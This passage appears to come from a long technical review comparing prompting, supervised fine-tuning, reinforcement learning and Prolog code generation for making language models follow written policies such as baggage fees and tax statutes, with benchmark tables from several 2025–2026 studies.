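| Essays (agreement, higher is better) | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.379 | 0.017 |
| Relevance of scientific papers (ranking quality, higher is better) | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.874 |
| Product reviews (average error in stars, lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 1.93 |
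| Summaries (correlation, higher is better) | 0.398 | 0.456 | 0.466 | 0.168 |

RL did better than the prompt alone on all four tasks, though it added almost nothing on summaries. On two of the tasks, a larger model without this training did better than the small RL-trained model. With the rules in its prompt, DeepSeek-V2.5 had an average error of 0.21 stars on reviews and a correlation of 0.586 on summaries.

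The SFT results are a poor measure of the method. The fine-tuned model was off by 1.93 stars on average, even though always guessing three stars would never be off by more than two. It also did worse than the untrained model on three of the tasks. These errors probably came from the training set-up.

It is also unclear how much of the RL model's gain comes from following the rules. The reward measured agreement with human scores, not whether the model had applied the rule it was given. The study doesn't include a comparison with RL without the rules, which would have shown what the rules contributed. The model may have improved so much on reviews simply because it learned how people use a five-star scale.

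### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

Chu and colleagues directly tested the claim about changing rules. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers started from the same lightly fine-tuned model, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal amounts of compute. The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, both under the changed rules.

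| Task | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The collapse after SFT is more striking than the gains from RL. On the text version of the card game, the RL-trained model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule. Part of its improvement also depended on a verifier's feedback after each attempt and the chance to try again, which a real system might lack. RL improved performance under the new rule by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

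*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced the collapse to training prompts that never varied the rule, so the model did not need to use it. The researchers tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". They told it to answer with numbers instead but kept scoring it on the old words. It succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instruction.

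They then varied the rule in the training prompts, for instance by replacing the four commands with random words that the prompt defined. They also tried training on chains-of-thought. These are the Qwen model's success rates on four kinds of test:

| Training | Sokoban, new commands (%) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes (%) | Cards, new values (%) | Cards, five instead of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
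| SFT on answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 84 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on chains-of-thought | 22 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on chains-of-thought, varied prompts | 100 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 55 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

With varied prompts, the model learned to read the instruction, and chains-of-thought helped it with harder problems. Results were similar for a Llama model, except that RL did better with five cards. These results refute the idea that SFT must memorise. They are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the chains-of-thought came from another model already trained with RL on the same tasks. The RL runs used for comparison were also poor. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on, compared with 99% after SFT.

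Later replies moved from games to mathematics. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some earlier studies had stopped training too soon. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains-of-thought, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its IFEval score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training. InternLM2.5-20B, however, ended 4 points below its starting score. All three main models did better on IFEval when the researchers removed the chains-of-thought from the training data, so reasoning that transfers to science or code does not necessarily improve compliance. Training on long chains-of-thought also made the models less resistant to harmful requests.

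Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out in November that comparisons often give RL much more data than SFT. RL might generate eight attempts per problem while SFT uses one correct solution. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, RL on mathematics raised average performance on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem fell short of RL. It came close with as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and matched RL when the researchers added 98,000 incorrect solutions, which may contain useful steps. The larger sets also included more rare solution methods.

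SFT did better than RL when 90% of this larger dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model. A developer following that recipe would still have to run RL first, but the finding is useful for passing a trained skill on to other models.

The dispute has narrowed but is not settled. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still started from RL's advantage in models that handle images, and tried to reduce it by filtering the SFT data. RL seems to generalise better than SFT on fixed prompts with few solutions. Much of the difference comes from the variety of the data, and RL produces some of that variety automatically because the model keeps writing new attempts.

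### From short rules to long specifications

The rules were short in nearly all of these experiments. Lin and colleagues limited RL prompts to 1,000 tokens, and Meng and Mao limited them to 2,048. The longest problems in RuleReasoner's tests had fewer than 2,750 tokens. The tax statutes in DeonticBench and the longest company policies are far longer. RuleReasoner's accuracy on new domains also fell from 86.7% on easy problems to 63.0% on hard ones, and irrelevant rules lowered its performance further. A long specification is likely to involve both hard problems and irrelevant rules.

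The closest evidence on longer rules is the annotation study by Dai and colleagues. RL transferred to a new guideline better than SFT did, but the RL-trained model still performed worse than a stronger model that was only prompted. The benefits of RL have been uneven on statutes and fees.

The experiments on changed rules support keeping the rules in the training prompt and varying them, whatever the length of the specification. The baggage model's prompt could list a $120 oversize surcharge in one case and $175 in the next, with the verifier calculating the correct total each time. The model would then have to read the fee to earn the reward. The models that coped with new rules in these studies always had those rules in their prompts, so the results don't show that a model would follow a revision that isn't in its prompt. RL is also a poor way to store new knowledge in the weights.

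A good verifier can also make training less necessary. If a program can already calculate every baggage fee, the airline could have the model collect the facts from the customer and let the program calculate the fee. RL is more useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a travel plan that must satisfy twenty rules, or where the difficult part is matching a customer's description of events to the terms of the policy.

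## Can rules learned in training replace the text of the rules?

Keeping a specification in the prompt adds to running costs. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* estimates that the policies of commercial assistants cost 20 to 250 times as much to process as the users' own queries. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of building customer-service agents, notes that a leading model with the policy in its prompt already makes a good agent if the budget is unlimited. Developers turn to shorter prompts and cheaper models to reduce costs.

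Supporters of internalisation also hope it will improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a failure on τ-bench's airline policy, which gives a silver member in economy class two free checked bags. Claude 4 Sonnet, with that policy in its prompt, changed such a customer's flights correctly but then charged for the second bag. A model trained on thousands of cases involving the allowance might have avoided this error.

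The other side wants to keep the rules as text that people can edit and the model can quote. Researchers trained the *BabelSafe* classifier on old and new rules, one set after the other, and it scored equally on both. This is evidence that the second round of training did not erase the first. It does not show how the classifier would handle a rule it had never seen, so it supports this side less than it seems to.

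### Replacing a policy with its name

Liu and colleagues generated their artificial policies with a program called CC-Gen, which also produces databases, software tools, user requests and the correct sequence of actions for each request. To complete a task, the agent looks up records, calculates several values and passes them to a tool. The formulas are arbitrary, so the model has to know the policy and can't rely on general knowledge. One value, for example, is the average of a database entry, 26 and 96.

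CC-Gen can vary the number of databases, the number of tasks, the difficulty of the user's request and the workflow depth, which is the number of nested "if" conditions. In the invented baggage policy, a fee that depends only on membership has a depth of one. If it also depends on whether this is the first bag, and then on whether the bag is overweight, the depth is three. In early tests, extra databases made little difference, and greater depth hurt performance most.

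The main experiments used five types of task with five values each, and a request counts as solved only if every action is correct.

In the internalised version, the prompt contains a short identifier such as "Policy-1356X" in place of the policy. The simpler training method was SFT on between 1,000 and 30,000 worked trajectories, which are complete records of a request, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The researchers constructed the reasoning themselves. The full method puts a stage of continued pretraining before SFT. The model first sorts the policy's statements by type, then generates training text to suit each type:

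| Type of rule | Example | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases, questions and answers |
| Behavioural | Get the customer's explicit consent before changing a booking | About 1,000 demonstrations of compliant behaviour per rule |
| Conditional | The free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class | Questions about every branch, and about 5,000 simulated cases for each complex rule |

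A policy with 25 conditional rules can produce up to 125,000 simulated cases. Liu and colleagues report that the full method works with only 1,000 trajectories, but these are in addition to this much larger body of generated text. Generating the text takes computing power but no human labour, though somebody may have to check it. On τ-bench's real policies, the sorting step found every complex conditional rule but only 60% of the factual ones.

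### Weak models gain more than strong ones

The table gives the percentage of requests solved after training on 30,000 trajectories. Both models have 32 billion parameters, but Qwen3 is newer and much better at using tools.

| Model | Workflow depth | Policy in the prompt | SFT | Continued pretraining, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4 | 59 | 90 |
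| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

Training greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, but Qwen3-32B did slightly worse after training than it had with the policy in its prompt. Continued pretraining helped both models most when trajectories were scarce. With 1,000 trajectories at a depth of three, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0% with SFT alone and 36% with the full method.

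Some of Qwen2.5-32B's gain probably came from learning a basic skill rather than memorising the policy. With the policy in the prompt, it solved only 7% of requests at a depth of one, whereas Qwen3-8B, a quarter of its size, solved 59%. Qwen2.5-32B must have lacked some basic skill the task requires, and 30,000 worked trajectories would teach both that skill and the rules. Training on the same trajectories with the policy left in the prompt would have separated the two effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

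Qwen3-32B's losses seem to be partly due to the researchers' hand-made reasoning, which suited it badly. When the model trained on its own reasoning instead, SFT reached 46% at a depth of three and the full method reached 58%, five points above its score with the rules in the prompt. A strong model can therefore match its prompted performance without the text of the rules, and perhaps slightly exceed it, though every result in the study comes from a single run.

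Most of the benefit of continued pretraining came from the generated text itself. Adding that text to the SFT data, without a separate pretraining stage, raised Qwen3-32B's score from 36% to 42%. Using it for continued pretraining added another 5 points. Leaving out the simulated cases lowered the score by 3 points.

Results were much weaker in the one test on policies written by people. Liu and colleagues converted τ-bench's retail tasks into single requests and trained Qwen3-32B on 282 of its own successful trajectories. The model solved 26.96% of the tasks with the policy in the prompt, 23.48% after SFT and 28.70% after the full method. The retail test has 115 tasks, so the full method solved two more than the prompt did. The full method cut the input by 34.8%, far less than on the artificial policies.

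Better evidence that weak models benefit comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. In their method a "student" model answers without the prompt, while a "teacher" model that does have the prompt estimates how probable each of the student's tokens should be. Training reduces the average over tokens of

KL( student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

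where x is the question, c is the prompt to be internalised, y is the student's answer and KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The method needs no correct answers, only a teacher that behaves better with the prompt than without it.

The table gives accuracy on 500 questions of each kind. The safety questions ask whether a text is harmful.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt in place | Prompt internalised |
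|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety classification | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety classification | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |

Internalisation beat the prompt in every case, and by more in the smaller model. However, the prompts gave general instructions for a task, without nested conditions like those in CC-Gen. Training on thousands of similar questions may also have helped the student models in ways unrelated to the prompt.

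### Adding reinforcement learning

*Multimodal Policy Internalization* tests whether RL can take internalisation further. It uses two kinds of policy for a model that handles images and text. The first is a tree of yes-or-no conditions about pictures of simple objects. The model might check for a cyan object, then for a small one among those, and so on until it reaches the right response. The deepest trees have six levels and 55 possible responses, and in one version small pictures replace some of the words. The second kind of policy has 24 rules for choosing between versions of software tools according to the user's profile. It has only 451 training examples and 106 test cases.

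The study's own method, TriMPI, has three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on sequences that contain the policy itself, followed by a question, the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn to predict the policy's wording too.
2. SFT on chains-of-thought, with the policy removed from the prompt.
3. RL with GRPO or a close relative. The model writes half the attempts in each group with the policy in its prompt, but training treats them as if it had written them without it.

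The last step helps when every attempt in a group fails. A model working from memory rarely reaches the right answer on a deep tree, but attempts made with the policy text supply some successes to reinforce. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, with Claude 4 Sonnet for comparison. The tool scores cover both choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs.

| Method | Six-level tree, words only | Six-level tree, words and pictures | Tool rules |
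|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 13.2 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT on answers | 15.2 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| SFT on chains-of-thought | 17.8 | 14.3 | 54.5 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT on chains-of-thought | 22.8 | 27.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT on chains-of-thought, then GRPO | 47.1 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| All three stages, with GRPO | 65.9 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, policy in the prompt | 90.1 | 77.8 | 56.0 |

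Chains-of-thought seem to add little to SFT on the six-level trees, but SFT on answers used 20,000 examples and SFT on chains-of-thought only about 2,500. On four-level trees in words, SFT on chains-of-thought scored 49.1% and SFT on answers 25.7%, despite the smaller training set. On the tool rules, where both used the same number of examples, reasoning added nearly 14 points.

RL produced the largest gains on the trees. It too had 20,000 questions, but that explains only part of its lead. GRPO limited to the smaller set still reached 34.1% on the trees in words and 54.0% on those with pictures, well above SFT.

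A small model trained in three stages outperformed Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger prompted model, on two of the three policies but did worse on the one written entirely in words. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. The small model would still be far cheaper to run, with up to 93.9% fewer prompt tokens than before internalisation.

### How SFT and RL differ as ways to store rules

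RL came after SFT in all of those runs. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that standard RL stores almost nothing in the model without SFT first. They gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a popular library of mathematical tools for programmers. The function that calculates an average became "zwc.kocito". The test problems are easy but can't be solved without knowing the new names. Given 64 attempts at each problem that needs a single function, Qwen3-8B solved 85.3% of these problems at least once with the relevant documentation in the prompt, and none without it.

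The researchers then trained the model on solutions it had written with the documentation in view. In some runs they left the documentation in the training prompts, and in others they removed it. They ran all the tests in the table without documentation and averaged the scores over five attempts.

| Qwen3-8B | Problems needing one function (%) | Problems needing several (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, documentation kept in training | 0 | 0 |
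| SFT, documentation removed | 39.6 | 11.6 |
| RL, documentation removed | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then RL, documentation removed | 54.4 | 17.9 |
| Written notes from earlier attempts, no training | 47.1 | 15.5 |

To find out why RL failed, Yuan and colleagues built a version of it that closely imitated SFT. It reinforced correct solutions, ignored incorrect ones and had no clipping. This version scored 51.0% on the one-function problems. Restoring RL's usual lower learning rate cut the score to 31.7%, as did a smaller batch size. Restoring either clipping or GRPO's advantages cut it to zero.

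Clipping seriously hinders learning when a token is part of a name the model has never seen. If the limit is 20%, a name with a probability of one in a million gains nothing further once it reaches 1.2 in a million. The researchers suggest that GRPO's negative advantages also erase a new name before the model has learned it firmly, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

After the model learned the names through SFT, RL improved how it used them. In a sample of failed solutions, the share calling methods that the library's data objects don't have fell from 37% to 10%. RL did little to correct incorrectly recalled function names or inputs.

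A model can discover an ordinary policy by trial and error more easily than a nonsense name. For example, it can easily guess that a surcharge is $175, and RL might then reward and reinforce that guess. SE-Bench therefore probably exaggerates how badly RL would do on company rules. The order it recommends, SFT first and RL second, still agrees with the results of *Multimodal Policy Internalization*.

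After SFT with the documentation in the prompt, the model retained none of it. *Multimodal Policy Internalization* likewise reports near-random performance when the policy is present in training and absent afterwards. In the experiments on changed rules, however, keeping the rules in the training prompt and varying them worked better. Training prompts therefore have to omit the rules if the model is to recall them from memory, but include them if it is to follow whatever version it receives.

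A model that remembers rules reliably may still struggle to reason with several together. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Ke and colleagues (2026) introduced RULER, which has 32,000 questions based on 1,000 expert-selected rules for emergency response. They chose this field because it has many rule books but few recorded incidents to learn from. The questions test whether a model can remember a rule, apply one rule, or reason with several together. Across five models and five ways of improving them, models could reliably remember and apply single rules, but scores for reasoning with several levelled off at 5.4 out of 10.

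Their remedy, RAMPS, targets the model's reasoning. A search program, guided by the rules, tries many chains of reasoning steps and produces 12,000 examples with a judgement on each step. The researchers use these to train a reward model, which picks the most promising lines of reasoning while the main model is answering. The score for several rules rose to 7.7. On this evidence, a developer whose model can already recite the rules should focus further training on combining them, much as Liu and colleagues do with their simulated cases.

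### What happens when the rules change

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of changing a policy after training. An override prompt contains the policy's identifier and the text of the changed rules, while a substitution prompt contains the full text of a new policy. *Multimodal Policy Internalization* reports a very different result from similar tests, which used either a new tree under the old name or altered tool rules. In the table, "full method" means continued pretraining and SFT for Liu and colleagues, and all three stages with GRPO for the other study.

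| Test | Before training (%) | After SFT on chains-of-thought (%) | After the full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Gen, some rules overridden | 53 | 0 | 25 |
| CC-Gen, whole policy substituted | 53 | 0 | 5 |
| New six-level tree, words only | 13.2 | 16.4 | 48.7 |
| New six-level tree, words and pictures | 6.6 | 25.2 | 82.7 |
| Altered tool rules | 19.4 | 38.7 | 63.0 |

(The CC-Gen rows are for Qwen3-32B at a depth of three, after 30,000 trajectories. With fewer trajectories, the full method managed at most 8% on substitution.)

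The substitution result is the more alarming of the two for CC-Gen. The prompt contained everything the untrained model had needed to solve about half the requests, so training had nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow this kind of policy from the prompt. An ordinary test would have missed the damage, since the model's IFEval score was 44% before training and stayed between 43% and 47% after the full method. This suggests that the invented airline's model, if trained on the $150 surcharge, might keep charging it even with the new $175 fee in its prompt.

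Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed policies so poorly at the start that it had little skill to lose. Its training on trees also covered ten policies in the same format and included their text in the first stage, so it could learn how to read such a policy. Liu and colleagues trained on one policy at a time in their main experiments and always replaced its text with the identifier. Their results may therefore show a risk of narrow training more than of internalisation in general. Even with the better method, accuracy fell under new rules, from 65.9% to 48.7% on trees described in words and from 81.1% to 63.0% on tools.

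Putting the original text back in the prompt is also risky, because it can lower a trained model's score. Restoring the old policy to the prompt of the model trained in all three stages cut its score from 65.9% to 35.2% on trees in words and from 81.1% to 66.8% on tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *When Context Returns*, using the distillation method of Ye and colleagues. In 8 of 14 set-ups, showing a trained model the prompt it had internalised lowered its accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

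The explanation of Wang and colleagues is that training shapes how the model behaves without the text and leaves its behaviour with the text unconstrained. They therefore add a penalty for any difference between the two,

β × KL( model(y | x) ‖ model(y | x, c) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation holds the first term fixed, so that only the behaviour with the text moves. This made correct answers less likely to flip in 12 of the 14 set-ups, by 7.2 points on average across all of them. Many of the prompts were hints for games or general advice on mathematics, so nobody yet knows how well the penalty would work for a long policy.

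Internalisation also makes compliance harder to audit. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of trajectories from 1,000 to 30,000, Qwen3-32B's success on requests rose from 16% to 47%, but its score on questions about what the policy said fell from 59% to 13%. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives examples of models that, after SFT with the instructions removed, still referred to named policies and prompt instructions that were not in their input. An auditor cannot check such a reference against the prompt, and would need to know which version of the policy the model was trained on.

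Each round of training can damage unrelated abilities too. After SFT on the 451 tool examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 31.7% to 10.4%. With the three-stage method, it rose to 35.8%. But the three-stage method lowered accuracy on a test of recognising harmful responses from 87.2% to about 76%, and SFT on the trees with pictures lowered it to 53.0%.

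### When internalisation pays

The saving depends on how many requests arrive before the next rule change. If the policy has L tokens, each costing c to process, and a new round of data generation, training and testing costs T, internalisation pays for itself only when the number of requests between changes exceeds

T / (L × c).

Suppose a policy has 10,000 tokens, input costs $1 per million tokens and each training update costs $20,000. Leaving the policy out of the prompt saves one cent per request, so the airline needs two million requests between policy changes to break even. If the provider gives a 90% discount on text it has stored from earlier requests, the airline needs 20 million. An agent that calls the model ten times per conversation breaks even after a tenth as many conversations as one that calls it once, because each call would otherwise include the policy.

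The formula assumes the same model is used whether the rules are learned in training or given in the prompt. The case for internalisation is much stronger when training lets a cheap model replace an expensive one, as it might have done for the tool rules. It is weakest for a capable model that already follows the prompt well. Qwen3-32B gained at most five points from internalising a policy, and it lost accuracy in the usual set-up.

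Internalisation therefore suits a weak base model with stable rules and a high volume of requests. A voice assistant that must choose among the same few tools millions of times a day is a plausible candidate. Tax rates and baggage fees are poor candidates because they change on a schedule and customers may ask to see the rule. An airline could still train a small model on the parts of its procedure that rarely change, such as which facts to collect and in what order to check them. The model would look up the current fees each time, and the fees in its training prompts would need to vary too.

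## Prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generated code on the same rules

Most of the experiments described so far test one or two methods on rules that no other study uses, so their scores are not directly comparable. DeonticBench, which Dou and colleagues released in April 2026, comes closest to a common test. The researchers used it to compare prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems in tax, baggage, immigration and housing law. They also had the model write the rules as a program, which a solver ran to get the answer.

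### A rule as a program

In Prolog, a programmer states rules and facts, and a solver searches for an answer that follows from them. Part of the invented baggage policy would look like this:

```
first_bag(member, 0).
first_bag(non_member, 40).
overweight(Lb, 100) :- Lb > 50.
overweight(Lb, 0)   :- Lb =< 50.
oversize(In, 150)   :- In > 62.
oversize(In, 0)     :- In =< 62.
surcharge(Lb, In, Fee) :- overweight(Lb, A), oversize(In, B), Fee is max(A, B).
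```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capitalised words are variables. The last line charges only the higher of the two surcharges. The next line asks for the bill of a member whose second bag weighs 55 lb and measures 65 inches:

```
?- first_bag(member, F), surcharge(55, 65, S), Total is F + 50 + S.
```

The solver returns a total of $200. It adds correctly and applies every rule in the program, but it handles only the computation, which is one of the five steps from rule to answer. The model still has to find the rules, interpret them and match the facts to them. If the model writes A + B instead of max(A, B), the solver will return the wrong total, $300.

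### The DeonticBench problems

| Task | What the model must answer | Problems | Hard subset | Average length of the rules (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | How much tax a person owes | 100 | 35 | 6,118 |
| Tax claim | Whether a claim follows from the statute | 276 | 30 | 6,118 |
| Baggage | What a passenger pays in total | 300 | 80 | 3,626 |
| Housing | A yes-or-no question on a state's eviction law | 5,314 | 78 | 2,219 |
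| Immigration | Whether an appeal succeeds | 242 | 28 | 436 |

The baggage problems come from RuleArena. The researchers built the immigration problems themselves from published decisions of the US immigration appeals office.

Every prompt contains the relevant rules. The model either answers directly, writes a complete Prolog program, or writes one after seeing worked programs for other cases. Dou and colleagues supply one or two of these worked programs. A tax or baggage total counts as correct if it is within $1 of the accepted answer. The other three tasks are scored by macro-F1, on which random guessing would score about 50. A program that fails to run counts as a wrong answer.

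The main results cover only the hard subsets. To find hard problems, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs for every problem twice, flagged any problem with at least one failure, and removed noisy or ambiguous ones by hand. This biases the comparison with direct answers against code, because it excludes problems that the three models always solved in Prolog, even if they did badly when answering them directly.

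### Baggage fees and tax bills

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two numerical tasks.

| Model | Baggage, direct | Baggage, code | Baggage, code with examples | Tax, direct | Tax, code | Tax, code with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 |
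| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47.0 | 25.6 | 95.5 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.8 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 32.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

On baggage fees, code with examples was the best method for all six models. Code without examples was no better than a direct answer for any model except GPT-5.1, so the examples must account for most of the gain. All the baggage problems use the same airline's policy, so a worked program for one passenger already contains much of the fee schedule in correct Prolog, and the model mostly has to substitute the new passenger's bags. The study did not test direct answers with worked examples, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on code. In RuleArena, an example in ordinary language also helped, but less.

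The examples also show that the free bags are whichever ones give the lowest total, a convention that is easy to miss. In one problem, Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket with four checked bags. Two are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. Three of the bags each incur a $200 surcharge whether or not they are free. The other weighs 54 lb and measures 63 inches. Its surcharge is $30 if it is one of the free bags, which have a higher weight limit, and $100 if it is a paid one. The accepted total of $1,166 counts it as free. A program that treats the first two bags on the list as free gets $1,236. The reference program tries every possible pair of free bags and keeps the lowest total, and a model can copy that procedure from an example.

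This helps explain why the OpenAI models' persistent baggage failures were all numerical when the prompt included examples, and 75% numerical when it didn't, even though a solver did the arithmetic. Dou and colleagues count wrong thresholds and the wrong choice of free bags as numerical errors. The model had written these errors into the formula, which the solver then calculated correctly.

On tax bills, the examples did not help most of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with direct answers, and the four OpenAI models did best with code but no examples. Adding examples cut o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2%, possibly because different tax problems draw on different parts of the statute. One problem concerns a widow who supports her son and has hired six farm workers. Solving it requires the brackets for surviving spouses and a tax on employers, both of which would be missing from a program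 modelled on a simpler return.

The tax results are also much less certain, because the hard subset has only 35 problems. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about 26% to 57% for direct answers and 9% to 34% for code with examples, so they overlap. For o3 on baggage fees, the intervals are 26% to 49% and 84% to 96%, so the difference is clear.

### Yes-or-no questions

Code has no consistent advantage on the tasks that don't require a sum. On tax claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 when answering directly and 28.7 with code and examples. On housing law, every model did better with code. Direct answers scored between 17 and 32, and code without examples scored between 31 and 46.

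All the housing scores are below what guessing would achieve. This is partly because the researchers selected problems that models had got wrong, but such low scores also suggest that the models consistently favoured the answer the benchmark rejects. More than 90% of the OpenAI models' persistent housing failures involved the wrong rule, with or without examples. The statute was in the prompt, so retrieval can't have caused these failures. Wrong-rule failures also include misreadings, which some of the questions make likely. One asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The statute gives jurisdiction to district and municipal courts, but a later section says the municipal court is a proper place to start a case in districts where no district court operates. The accepted answer is "yes". A solver can't help with such a question until somebody has decided how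 to read the two sections together.

### More reasoning and newer models

To test whether more reasoning would help, Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two open reasoning models on the hard tax bills at low, medium and high effort, using all three prompt styles. The results, reported in an appendix, show that more effort didn't consistently raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. With 35 problems, the test could easily miss a gain of a few points, but it would probably have shown a gain as large as the one from examples on baggage fees.

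OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers of the open models have since replaced every model in the table above, so the scores describe only 2025's models. The closest thing to an update is *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a June study by some of the same researchers. They stored the statute as a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools, instead of putting it in the prompt, and let the model run Python. The table below shows accuracy on the hard tax bills with Terminus-KIRA, the more elaborate of two systems for running the model.

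| Model | Statute in the prompt (%) | Searchable statute and Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 30.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0 | 11.4 |

The researchers conclude that the tools help leading models and harm open ones. But the highest score in the table belongs to Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the open Qwen3.5 models they tested, so capability seems to matter more than whether a model's weights are open. A ten-minute limit also hurt the open models' results, because a quarter of their attempts under this system exceeded it. On baggage fees, Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 19.2% to zero.

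Since the model gained both a search tool and a calculator, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The baseline scores are also too sensitive to the set-up to be a good basis for ranking models. GPT-5.1 answered 86.3% of the hard baggage problems correctly without tools in *DAR*, but only 28.4% in the original study, and Dou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Newer models probably do better on tax, because GPT-6.1-Sol scored high on it in the October 2026 tests by Yuan and colleagues. Those tests used different problems, though, so the score doesn't measure progress on DeonticBench.

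### Wrong answers and refusals

Code has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A faulty program often crashes, so the user knows there is no answer, while a model that answers directly nearly always produces a number. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) measured the value of this advantage on all 100 tax bills, not just a selection of hard cases.

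The estimated cost of relying on each method depends on its errors and refusals. An overestimate costs the taxpayer the excess. An underestimate costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, and nothing otherwise. A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends to file a return.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
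| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, code | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, code | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, two direct answers that must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| Always refer the case to a person | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |

Code raised o3's accuracy by 19 points and lowered GPT-5's by 23. But both models gave fewer wrong answers with code, which reduced GPT-5's estimated cost despite its lower accuracy. The cost estimates depend heavily on a few large errors. For GPT-5's direct answers, the margin of error is about $288, nearly as large as the estimate itself.

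A developer can get a similar warning without any code by asking the model the same question twice and rejecting answers that disagree. That check kept 73 of GPT-5's 76 correct answers and cut its wrong answers from 24 to 9, fewer than remained with code. So the ability to refuse is not in itself a reason to use a solver. A separate advantage of a program is that an auditor can read and rerun it.

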